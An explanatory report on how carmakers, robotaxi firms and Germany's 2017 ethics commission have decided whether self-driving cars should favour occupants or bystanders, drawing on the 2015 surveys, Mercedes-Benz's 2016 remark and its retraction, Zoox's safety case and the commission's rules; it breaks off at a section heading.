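# Occupants or bystanders: how carmakers and regulators have settled whom a self-driving car protects

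## Why someone has to decide whom the car protects

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and watches the traffic without human help for at least part of a journey. The hardware and software that do this are called an automated driving system, or ADS. Most of what an ADS does to protect the people inside the car (its occupants) also protects the people outside it (bystanders), because avoiding a crash keeps both from harm. But some manoeuvres make the occupants a little safer and a cyclist a little less safe, or the reverse. The software has to do something in these situations, so someone has to decide in advance whose safety it will favour. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, carmakers and legislators have argued over whose safety that should be and who should decide.

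### Cars that drive themselves and cars that only help

Unlike the driver assistance in many ordinary cars, an ADS does not need a human to watch the road. The usual scale of automation, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from level 0 to level 5. Sui (2023) explains the levels in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*. Cars at levels 1 and 2 help with functions such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. At level 3 the system handles all of the driving under certain conditions, while a person stays ready to take over. Level 4 needs no such person as long as its conditions hold, and level 5 works under all conditions. This report uses ADS to mean a system at level 3 or above. Below level 3, an attentive driver can still override the machine, so the last-second choice of whom to protect belongs, at least formally, to a person.

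Most members of the public who ride in a car driven by an ADS ride in robotaxis, which they hail by phone and which have nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company says little about its fleet, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with a total of over 3,500 across all the cities listed. Ride counts are firmer, at least in California, where the state regulator collects them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides there for September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars drive nearly half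 of their miles in the state without a passenger, so on those miles there is no occupant to weigh against anyone else. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that other companies are expanding their fleets on three continents and that a new driverless service is running on the Las Vegas Strip.

The other kind of vehicle is a private car that takes over on the motorway and lets its owner look away from the road. Mercedes-Benz put one on sale in Germany in 2022, but much of the activity is still preparation. General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and has given no date for its other models (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China,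 eyes 2027*).

### The unavoidable crash and the ordinary lane

People who ask whom a self-driving car should protect usually have in mind a dilemma situation, an unavoidable crash in which every possible manoeuvre seriously harms someone. For example, a car is travelling down a narrow street within the speed limit when a child runs out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to stop, and a lorry is coming the other way. Going straight would kill the child, and swerving would send the car and its occupants into the lorry. Such cases are rare, and some engineers doubt that they deserve the attention they get. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reply in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that with millions of cars on the road, even unlikely events will happen.

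Risk distribution is a much more common form of the same question, and it doesn't require an emergency. When a car drives with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving away from the lorry brings it closer to the cyclist. Thousands of trips may pass without a collision, but over enough trips somebody gets hit, and the car's usual position affects who. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point to a 2014 Google patent for a car that shifts within its lane to gain distance from a large vehicle such as a truck, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also allows for the opposite policy of giving more room to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. Other Google patents add a formula for weighing such risks. These patents are evidence of what Google has considered,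 but they don't establish how its cars behave.

Telling the car to brake and stay in its lane doesn't settle every case. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites findings that the public seems to like this as a default, whether or not it leads to the best outcome in the case at hand. It might be enough for the child and the lorry. It doesn't help with the lorry and the cyclist, because the car always has to take some position within its lane, whether or not it brakes.

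Some writers treat the two forms as one because, if the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions are certain, and a policy on lane position in effect decides who will be in them. Krügel and Uhl accept the arithmetic but think it obscures a difference. In a dilemma situation, a crash is certain and only its severity is open, whereas choosing a lane position can mean accepting a higher chance of a minor collision to lower the chance of a terrible one, and a rule that ranks victims doesn't specify how to make that trade.

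### A reaction and a rule

A human driver who meets the child and the lorry has perhaps a second to react. The response is closer to a reflex than a policy, and a court will later ask whether it was excusable in someone with no time to think. Programmers can't use that excuse, because they have months to describe the situation, compare responses and pick one. Their choice then goes into every car that runs the software. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) note in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* that an automated car can carry instructions to protect its occupants, to avoid harming pedestrians or to keep total casualties down.

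Programmers also can't avoid the decision by leaving it out of the code. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that the software needs a rule for such cases even if they never arise. Without an explicit rule about occupants and bystanders, a car will still do something when the child runs out. What it does will follow from code that somebody wrote for braking and steering in general, which sets a priority that nobody has examined.

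Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups who could make the decision: the people who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and governments. Robotaxis have weakened the buyers' claim, since a passenger who pays for a trip doesn't choose the car or its software. For private cars, Takaguchi and colleagues favour giving buyers some choice through a "personal ethical setting", but a manufacturer would have to build the setting and a regulator would have to allow it. Either way, the decision falls to manufacturers and regulators. Manufacturers have reason to be careful with it, as Mercedes-Benz learned after a 2016 interview in which the company seemed to put its customers first.

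How much a regulator learns about a car before it reaches the road depends on the legal system. The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority must examine and approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, under which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the federal regulator investigates afterwards and can demand a recall. An approving authority can insist on knowing how a design treats occupants and bystanders if the rules require it to ask. Under self-certification, federal officials may not examine this until something has gone wrong, unless a standard covers it.

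### What people said they wanted in 2015

The surveys that made this a public question are now more than ten years old. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six of them online between June and November 2015 and published the results in *Science* in 2016. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. The researchers concede that these participants don't necessarily represent the country.

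In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protecting the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimising casualties), the median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Approval of the sacrifice averaged 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved. In the third, 259 people imagined a family member beside them in the car. This lowered their moral rating of the sacrifice, but the rating stayed above the midpoint.

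Participants in the third survey rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as something for other people to have, but 33 as something to buy. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would like the others to cooperate but has a private reason not to cooperate themselves.

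A law binding everyone could in principle fix that, so the last two surveys were about such a law. In the fifth (376 people), participants judged self-sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made the decision. They were more willing to have the law require it of the algorithm, which is consistent with a driver acting on reflex and an algorithm following a rule, but average support was below the midpoint even for algorithms. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one subject to the law.

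Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if a casualty-minimising law put buyers off, people would go on driving themselves for longer, and the extra deaths could outnumber the lives the law saved. Their surveys tested only whether the law would put buyers off, and they did so by asking people about their intentions to buy a product that none of them could buy. The researchers also warned that the gap reflected opinion at the very start of a new public issue and might not last.

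### What later surveys repeated

The moral half of the finding has held up fairly well. Takaguchi and colleagues tabulate a dozen later studies from several countries, and in nearly all of them people mostly wanted the car to save the greater number. Imagining themselves as the passenger biases people's answers less than one might expect. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which most participants would sacrifice the passenger for the pedestrian even from the passenger's point of view. The format of the questions limits these results, though, because when one study offered the option of treating both groups equally, about 40% of respondents took it.

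Fewer researchers have asked about buying, and their results are less consistent. In the largest direct repeat, *Causes of Social Dilemma*, Morita and Managi analysed 14,829 responses from Japan in 2019. Participants again leaned towards swerving as the moral choice (an average of 59.4 out of 100) and again preferred to buy the car that wouldn't swerve, but only slightly (an average likelihood of 41.9, against 38.8 for the car that would). The American gap was about thirty points. The comparison is rough, since the American figures are medians and come from people who were picturing a relative in the car, but the Japanese gap is clearly small. Morita and Managi also found that the gap was wider among people who expected self-driving cars to reduce accidents, which suggests that a good safety record may not make the problem go away.

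Evidence from China is mixed. A survey of 580 people, summarised by Takaguchi and colleagues, found that people would pay more for cars that save their occupants but had no moral preference for saving the most lives. Of the 460 people Sui asked, 44% would buy a casualty-minimising car and 42% would buy one that put its owner first. Yet 77% would buy a "hybrid" that protects the owner in any conflict with pedestrians and saves the greater number when only pedestrians are at risk. When the owner's life is at stake, the hybrid does exactly what the owner-first car does, yet nearly twice as many people accepted it, and it's hard to see what changed apart from the description.

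The most pointed criticism of the original surveys came from Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), who objected in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* that participants imagined themselves only as passengers, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, later tested this by giving 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that swerves to save ten pedestrians and a car that stays on course. Those who pictured themselves as the passenger put about £10,000 less on the car that swerves. Those told they might be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians put about £30,000 more on it. A second experiment gave much the same result. The gap therefore depends on viewpoint, but it isn't quite an artefact. The 2015 wording reflects the position of someone choosing a car for the daily commute, who will be the passenger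 most of the time. The later wording is closer to the position of someone voting on a rule for all cars, who could be anybody.

Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan in 2021 and early 2022. In both countries, as in earlier research, people were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory setting than one that let them choose. Most British respondents wanted to save the most lives or their own family, while the Japanese respondents preferred to save pedestrians.

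These surveys all concern dilemma situations. Krügel and Uhl instead studied how people distribute risk, using a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right over 99 steps. The middle was safest for the car, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash to avoid a worse one. They did so just as much when asked to imagine themselves inside the car. A follow-up confirmed that nearly everyone knew the middle was safest. The sacrifice was modest, since even with five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend stays within ten steps of the middle. It was also hypothetical, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with real money, which participants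 would lose whenever "their" car crashed.

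## What manufacturers have said: Mercedes-Benz in 2016 and other companies since

Carmakers seldom say in public whom their cars would protect. At the Paris motor show in autumn 2016, however, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz executive in charge of driver assistance and active safety, told a reporter that a car which can be sure of saving only one person should "save the one in the car". Within a fortnight Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, retracted this, saying that it had made no such decision and that German law wouldn't allow one.

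### The remark and the denial

The remark became famous through the American magazine *Car and Driver*, which published it on 7 October 2016, according to Motor Authority. It had appeared in Australia two days earlier. Taylor (2016), in *Save the driver, says Benz*, reported that Mercedes would program its future level 4 cars to save their occupants, and treated this as settling the choice between saving one occupant and saving one or ten pedestrians. The *Car and Driver* version also covered level 5 cars.

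Mercedes issued its denial on a Tuesday, almost certainly 18 October. Morris (2016) reported the story on 15 October in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* without a denial, and added one in an update on 20 October.

As part of its denial, Mercedes said the press had misquoted von Hugo. According to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company complained that some of his words were missing and added that what he said didn't reflect its official position. Jalopnik's article doesn't include the words Mercedes said were missing. Its writer asked *Car and Driver*, which hadn't heard of any complaint.

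The printed versions agree closely, though they may not be independent. WGBH's *Carmakers Question the Future of the Automobile, the Driver and the Industry* (2016) names Michael Taylor as *Car and Driver*'s reporter in Paris, so the Australian and American stories probably come from a single interview. The Register (2016) took its quotations from a third magazine, Auto Express. They include the same verbal stumble as Taylor's text ("one thing, one death"), which *Car and Driver* had edited out. Such stumbles usually come from a recording, which makes outright invention unlikely.

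Daimler had a better defence than the one it used. In both Taylor's article and the *Car and Driver* passage, the claim that Mercedes *will program* its cars to put occupants first is the reporter's paraphrase. The quoted words are about what "you" should do if all you know for sure is that one death can be prevented. A safety manager thinking aloud about a hard case could say that before his company had decided anything. Mercedes also had no level 4 car on sale in 2016 to which a decision could apply.

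### Saving the people you know you can save

Von Hugo's reason for saving the occupants was uncertainty about what would happen to everyone else, not that the occupants had paid for the car. He told Taylor that you could sacrifice the car, but that such crashes are usually too complicated for anyone to predict what would happen next to the people you had spared. His conclusion was that you "save the ones you know you can save". Autohub's *Unfälle mit autonomen Autos*, a German news report, took him to mean that an uncontrolled swerve might kill the people it was meant to save. Morris found this reasoning more widely persuasive than an appeal to customers, because it directs the car to protect the lives it has most control over.

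It works in some cases and fails in others, depending on the number of people at risk and their chances of survival. Suppose the car carries one person and *n* people stand in its path. If it stays on course, all *n* die and the passenger lives. If it swerves, the passenger dies with probability *q*, and the people in the road escape with probability *s*; otherwise something else kills them all. Swerving therefore kills *q* + *n*(1 − *s*) people on average, which is fewer than *n* whenever *q* is less than *n* × *s*.

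With one pedestrian and a swerve that is certain to kill the passenger, swerving can never come out ahead, and any doubt about the pedestrian's escape tips the balance towards staying on course. In that case von Hugo is right. With ten pedestrians, swerving comes out ahead once their chance of escape passes one in ten, so a great deal of uncertainty about their fate still wouldn't justify saving the passenger. (All this assumes that the aim is to lose as few lives as possible. Von Hugo didn't say so, but it is the natural reading of his remark about preventing the one death you can.)

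A swerve is also seldom certain to kill the passenger, who has a seat belt, airbags and a car body designed to absorb a crash. Pedestrians and cyclists lack that protection, as Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) points out. If the passenger has an even chance of surviving the swerve, swerving is better even to save a single pedestrian, provided that the pedestrian's chance of escape is above one half. At town speeds, it may be clear that the passenger would survive hitting a parked van and that a pedestrian might not survive being hit. "Save the ones you know you can save" then favours the pedestrian. Von Hugo's reason supports a rule based on probabilities, which puts occupants first only when their survival is more certain.

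A rule that favours whoever is certain to be saved also doesn't help with distributing risk, because when a car positions itself between a lorry and a cyclist, nobody is certain to be saved.

### What Daimler put in its place

Jalopnik printed Daimler's statement in full, as seven points. In the first, Daimler denies that programmers or automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives. That rules out ranking people by age or by whether they are inside or outside the car. It less clearly rules out counting them, since a car could steer towards one person instead of ten without treating any of the ten as more valuable than the one.

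Daimler and von Hugo agreed on trying to prevent dilemmas. Daimler said it was working to avoid them completely through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy", and von Hugo had said that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing them. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) quotes an Intel document on pedestrians whom the car's sensors can't see, under which the car should choose a speed at which a child could emerge from behind a parked car without an accident. This removes the dilemma of the child who runs out from behind a van, but makes the occupants' journey slower. Prevention works only for hazards that the designers have foreseen, and Motor Authority pointed out at the time that it leaves open what to do when a crash is unavoidable.

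Daimler's third point was that there was "no instance" in which it had decided in favour of occupants, and that it aimed for the highest possible level of safety for all road users. The first claim covers only past decisions, and it does not mean that Daimler had decided to treat everyone equally. The aim is hard to apply in the situations that raise the question of whom to protect, such as the lane between the lorry and the cyclist, where there may be no position that is safest for everyone.

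The fourth point was the strongest. Daimler said that German law does not permit deciding in favour of one person and thus against another, and that other countries have similar laws. It named no statute. Germany had no law on automated driving in October 2016 (the first took effect in 2017), and Autohub noted that a federal ethics commission had begun to consider such questions only at the end of September. The claim must therefore have rested on general criminal and constitutional law. Read literally, it goes too far, because every manoeuvre in a dilemma favours somebody, including braking in a straight line, and a ban on favouring anybody would leave the car with no lawful move.

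Motor Authority summarised the claim more narrowly: it would be wrong, and possibly illegal, for a car to actively choose to harm someone in the hope of sparing its occupants. On this reading, the car may not steer into a person on the pavement to save its passenger, but it may still brake in its lane and hit the child who ran out, because it hasn't turned towards anyone. A car that followed Daimler's corrected position could therefore do what von Hugo's car would have done in the case of the child and the lorry. The two policies differ when protecting the occupants requires steering at somebody, which is a much smaller disagreement than the headlines implied.

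Daimler also called for an international debate, promised to implement both the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable", and repeated the complaint about misquotation. The promise left the decision to legislators and the public. But the 2015 surveys had just found that people's moral views conflicted with their buying intentions, so social acceptance gave programmers little guidance.

Jalopnik attributed the retreat to commercial concerns. A luxury brand that puts its customers first seems to be telling everyone else that rich people's cars will run them down, but putting pedestrians first tells buyers that their own car might kill them. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reaches the same conclusion about the whole industry, citing the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that manufacturers gain little by stating a principle because every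 possible one is open to compelling criticism.

### Pedestrians before cars, and people before groceries

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project (later Waymo), had already described nearly the opposite priority in a talk at a US government transport research centre on 1 December 2015, and his remarks caused far less trouble. According to Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, he said that the system works hardest to avoid vulnerable road users, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the official account of the talk, Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016), doesn't mention the ordering.

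Urmson's list ranks the things a car might hit and doesn't mention occupants, so the effect on them has to be inferred from what the car hits. If a concrete wall ranks as the least bad thing to hit, the car will sometimes hit the wall rather than a cyclist, and its passengers will take the impact. A strict reading therefore puts vulnerable road users ahead of occupants. Urmson may not have meant it so strictly, since "works hardest" could describe a weighting in which a large enough danger to the occupants would still take priority. The ordering also added little risk for occupants at the time, because the cars Google was testing in Mountain View drove at no more than 25 miles per hour, a speed at which people in seat belts usually survive hitting a wall. Occupants of a robotaxi on a motorway would face more risk under the same ordering.

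Urmson refused to rank individuals. He said that the car can't tell a convict from a nun, and that nobody can make a moral judgement of one person's worth against another's. Daimler's first point was much the same. A company can accept this point and still rank categories of road user by how easily they are hurt, as Google did.

The delivery company Nuro went further because its vehicle had no occupants to weigh against pedestrians. Its 2018 safety report, which Martinho and colleagues quote, describes a small driverless vehicle that carries groceries. In an unavoidable collision, Nuro wrote, such a vehicle has a "unique opportunity" to put humans, other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its contents. Popular Science reported the policy under the headline *This self-driving grocery delivery car will sacrifice itself to save pedestrians*. Nuro has since turned to licensing its driving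 software to carmakers and ride services, whose vehicles do carry passengers.

### Counting every injury alike

A company takes the least risk by saying that its cars protect everyone. At a Daimler symposium on law and ethics covered by Automotive Fleet, management board member Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt called the safety of all road users the top priority. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, spoke of "protecting all road users" in a company post (Waymo, 2023). Such statements are compatible with almost any way of dividing risk between a car's occupants and the people outside it.

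Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, came closer to addressing tradeoffs at a TechCrunch conference in October 2025. According to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*, she expected society to accept a fatal robotaxi crash if roads became safer overall. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objected that she was too willing to accept some deaths to prevent others, when the better aim is a transport system in which nobody dies. This dispute is about the total number of deaths, and Mawakana's claim would be the same whether the person killed was a passenger or a pedestrian.

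Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has published the most specific version of equal treatment. Its safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough, came out in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. According to the company's own text in CleanTechnica, *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the main measure is the estimated number of miles between events at three levels of severity: collisions, injuries and deaths. It counts harm to Zoox's passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles. Before any safety-relevant change to the software, the vehicle or the operation, Zoox updates the estimate and checks that it still meets a target derived from human crash records.

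Counting every death equally doesn't guarantee that people inside and outside the car are equally protected. Zoox's fatality figure would improve by the same amount whether a software change prevented two passenger deaths and caused one pedestrian death over the same mileage, or did the reverse. The total can't distinguish the two cases, and the framework has no separate target for people outside the car. Zoox concedes that a measure based on frequency will miss rare emergencies, and it partly makes up for both gaps with a set of simulated emergencies, especially ones involving vulnerable road users, in which the car must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver.

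### Companies that don't state a rule

Most companies have avoided the question, at least in formal documents. Martinho and colleagues collected 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held permits to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020. They found no discussion of a car having to choose whom to harm. The companies acknowledged that crashes would continue, and Nuro's remark about its cargo came closest to describing a dilemma. The reports were for investors, customers and regulators, and the researchers left out blog posts and web pages.

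Some carmakers' public statements about self-driving cars leave open whom the car protects. Taylor reported in 2016 that Volvo and Audi had promised to take responsibility for crashes their autonomous cars cause, but that promise only settles who pays. Volkswagen Group's *Highly automated and autonomous driving* presents the driverless ID. Buzz as part of connected and affordable transport for cities, and does not address whether occupants or bystanders take priority.

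Tesla's reason for not writing a rule is technical. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, explained in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that the company has replaced separate programs for seeing and planning with one neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. It did so partly because engineers found human values too hard to write as code. His example was a large puddle on a two-way road, where the car has to weigh the unpleasantness of driving through it against the risk of entering the oncoming lane. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he said that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and learn what humans value by training on human data.

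Elluswamy's description of how risk is distributed is unusually frank, and he rightly places the problem in ordinary driving. But human driving data records what people did from inside a car, often in a hurry, so it may well reflect a habit of protecting themselves. How people drive may also be poor evidence of how they think a car should drive. Tesla's engineers also influence the system's values by selecting which driving to train on and replaying old failures to see whether a newer network does better. In one replay Elluswamy showed, the original car had passed perhaps a bit too close to a pedestrian, a judgment somebody at Tesla had to make, and the newer network moved over sooner.

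Mercedes-Benz has moved to a different kind of standard since 2016. In the company's *Responsibility for technological progress* (2021), Christoph Höhmann, an engineer in its legal department, describes months of work with colleagues to turn German traffic law into technical requirements. As a benchmark for the car's driving, they considered the average driver and the professional, but recommended the reactions of "model drivers", which an internal committee adopted. For cases where another vehicle swerves so close that a collision is almost unavoidable, the company first works out what model drivers would do.

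That replaces a rule about whom to protect with a question about what a model driver would do, and the answer depends on how one imagines that driver. A model driver who meets the child and the lorry might brake and stay in lane, or might swerve and take the impact. Höhmann doesn't say which. The 2021 account gives more detail about procedure than Daimler's 2016 promise to follow law and public opinion. It describes lawyers, engineers and certification staff settling hard cases together inside the company, but doesn't disclose what they decided.

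### What an outsider could hold them to

Daimler dropped von Hugo's position eleven days after *Car and Driver* printed it, which suggests that an executive's remark does little to bind a company. Urmson's ordering comes only from a talk. Zoox's framework is more substantial because the company uses it to decide whether a change may go on the road, but Zoox both sets the target and judges whether it has met it. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company publishes neither the target nor its fleet's current figure, and never defines how much safer than a human a vehicle must be to count as "significantly safer". American self-certification doesn't fill the gap, because no federal performance standards cover these vehicles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

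Specific failures are easier to police. Two Zoox recalls, for example, did not require anyone to know how the company ranks passengers and pedestrians. In May 2025 Zoox told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a stopped car might in rare circumstances start moving again without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), made the fault public. Three weeks before it released its framework in 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene.

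Crash totals are public too, at least for the largest fleet. Waymo reports that over about 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 35 crashes. It gives separate results for pedestrians, which would help to reveal a fleet that was safe only for its passengers. But the figures imply roughly three such serious crashes, regardless of fault, which is far too few to show whether the software protects passengers or bystanders when somebody has to be hurt. Lane position would be a more practical test, because robotaxis pass lorries and cyclists all day and anyone with a camera could measure how much room they give to each.

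## Germany's ethics commission of 2017

Germany's federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, asked a commission in Berlin for ethical guidelines on self-driving cars. It first met on 30 September 2016, shortly before Daimler claimed in October that German law forbids a car to favour one person over another. The commission's chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws that conflict with Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. He and Dobrindt presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

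The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) has twenty rules and a longer commentary, mostly about cars at levels 4 and 5. The rules aren't law. The law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *guidance notes on automated driving published*, calls them recommendations to carmakers and operators, though courts might look to them in liability cases. Rules 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 bear on whom a car protects. They give a firm answer when a person's safety conflicts with property, but a much less certain one when an occupant's safety conflicts with a bystander's.

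### The five rules

In the German text, rule 2 puts protecting people (*Menschen*) before other considerations of usefulness, which would include convenience and faster journeys. The English version is less plain, because "protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations" sounds as if each individual outranks the greater good. Rule 2 also makes licensing depend on "a positive balance of risks", meaning that the cars must cause less harm than human drivers do. Like Zoox's fatality figure, this balance is a total that doesn't separate occupants from bystanders.

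Rule 5 calls for technology designed so that critical situations "do not arise in the first place". The means the commission listed include limiting cars to traffic environments they can control, better sensors and brakes, signals to people at risk and "intelligent" roads. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on using public opinion to guide what a car's software perceives, points out that nobody would introduce a car too cautious to be practicable, so such a car could never deliver the safety gain that rule 2 demands.

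Under the last part of rule 5, which covers ordinary driving, cars should drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". For a car between a lorry and a cyclist, this favours the cyclist. Taken literally, the English wording would give the cyclist all the available room, however close that brought the car to the lorry. In the German text, driving need only be considerate (*schonend*) towards weaker road users, so the occupants may have to accept some extra risk, but the commission didn't specify how much.

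Rule 7 gives the protection of human life "top priority" once a hazard is unavoidable, and requires designers to program the car to "accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents injury to people. A car should therefore hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian if its occupants will be unhurt. The commission conceded that the rule can go wrong, because the damaged property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or something on which a whole region's power supply depends. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. Rule 7 does not settle what the car should do if hitting the van might injure its occupants, since people are then at risk either way.

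Rule 8 covers choices between one life and another. These choices "depend on the actual specific situation", including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, and designers can't program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". The commission's reason came from criminal law. German courts ask separately whether an act was unlawful and whether the person deserves blame for it. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court reviewing the circumstances afterwards may not find the driver culpable. The commission doubted that anyone could turn this kind of leniency into instructions written in advance.

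Rule 8 doesn't ban programming for dilemmas. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) observes that crash algorithms make it possible for the first time to regulate the course of a dilemma accident in advance. She tests these algorithms against fundamental rights, above all human dignity, and then considers whether a statute is needed and what it should contain.

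Rule 9 limits what a program may do:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It prohibits designers from offsetting victims "against one another", that is, from treating lives like entries in an account, where ten saved cancel one taken.
- It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
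- It provides that parties involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

### Self-protection and sacrifice

On its face, the clause about non-involved parties favours bystanders, because the occupants wanted the journey and so mustn't survive it at a pedestrian's expense. But in section 1.7 of the commentary, the commission refused to require a car's driver or user to die for others. It stressed that this person's role is fixed in advance, presumably because a rule demanding the sacrifice would single out the occupant before the journey began. Self-protection is therefore "not per se subordinate to the protection of innocent parties". Yet the next sentence repeats that people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who aren't.

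The German original from the transport ministry, BMVI, uses the same word, *Unbeteiligte*, where the English has "innocent" and "non-involved", so the two passages can't be reconciled by treating these as different groups of people. The shared word also makes it hard to reconcile them through "per se" alone, by reading it to mean that self-protection is normally equal but gives way whenever a non-involved person is at risk. Section 1.7 is already about non-involved people, so that exception would apply to every case the rule covers.

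A better solution is to read "sacrifice" as directing a danger at someone who would otherwise have been safe. The car then may not swerve onto the pavement to save its passenger, but it needn't drive off a bridge to save a pedestrian in its path either. On this reading, the two sentences of section 1.7 can both be true. It fits what Daimler seems to have meant in 2016, and it gives the car's existing path a great deal of moral weight, since the person standing in that path bears the harm. It also doesn't settle what a car between a lorry and a cyclist should do, because that car has no existing path that could count as leaving things alone.

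Another possibility is that the two sentences restrict different people. Section 1.7 limits what others may impose on an occupant, and rule 9 limits what occupants and the companies behind the car may do to bystanders. On this view the state couldn't require a car to sacrifice its owner, but an owner might still choose a car that would. The commission didn't propose offering owners this choice, and it would be awkward in a family car, where one person's choice would also bind the children.

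### Who counts as non-involved

The commission never defined "non-involved". The term could mean people who take no part in traffic, or people who create no danger for others. A pedestrian on the pavement is non-involved in either sense. Someone crossing the road takes part in traffic but endangers hardly anyone, least of all people in a car. Rule 9 refers to *generating* risks, so the reading based on danger seems closer to the text, and it would protect the person crossing.

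It is less clear what follows if that person crossed against a red light. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes a "responsibility principle", under which the software considers how far each road user created the risk, judged by whether they obeyed the traffic rules. The principle also allows for differences between kinds of road user, as strict liability does. It is hard to apply to a small child who runs out from behind a parked van, because the child caused the emergency but no sensible person would hold them responsible for it. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) raise a further problem about the law that Germany passed in 2021. The car would have to ignore whether someone obeyed traffic rules if this were a personal characteristic comparable to age or gender, but they doubt that it is.

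Another driver counts as involved because they generate mobility risks as much as anyone does. A baby in that driver's back seat generates no such risks, but a self-driving car cannot hit the driver's car and spare the baby. To be useful in practice for people in other vehicles, the clause would have to treat everyone on board alike.

The robotaxi passenger is the hardest case to classify. Section 1.7 mentions the "driver or user", which suggests that a passenger counts as involved. The passenger ordered the trip, and without it the car might have been elsewhere. But the operating company chose the car, the software and the route, and the passenger has no more control over the danger than somebody on a bus. Rule 9 gives a pedestrian priority over the passenger if the passenger is involved, but gives neither priority if both are non-involved.

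### Children on a hillside road

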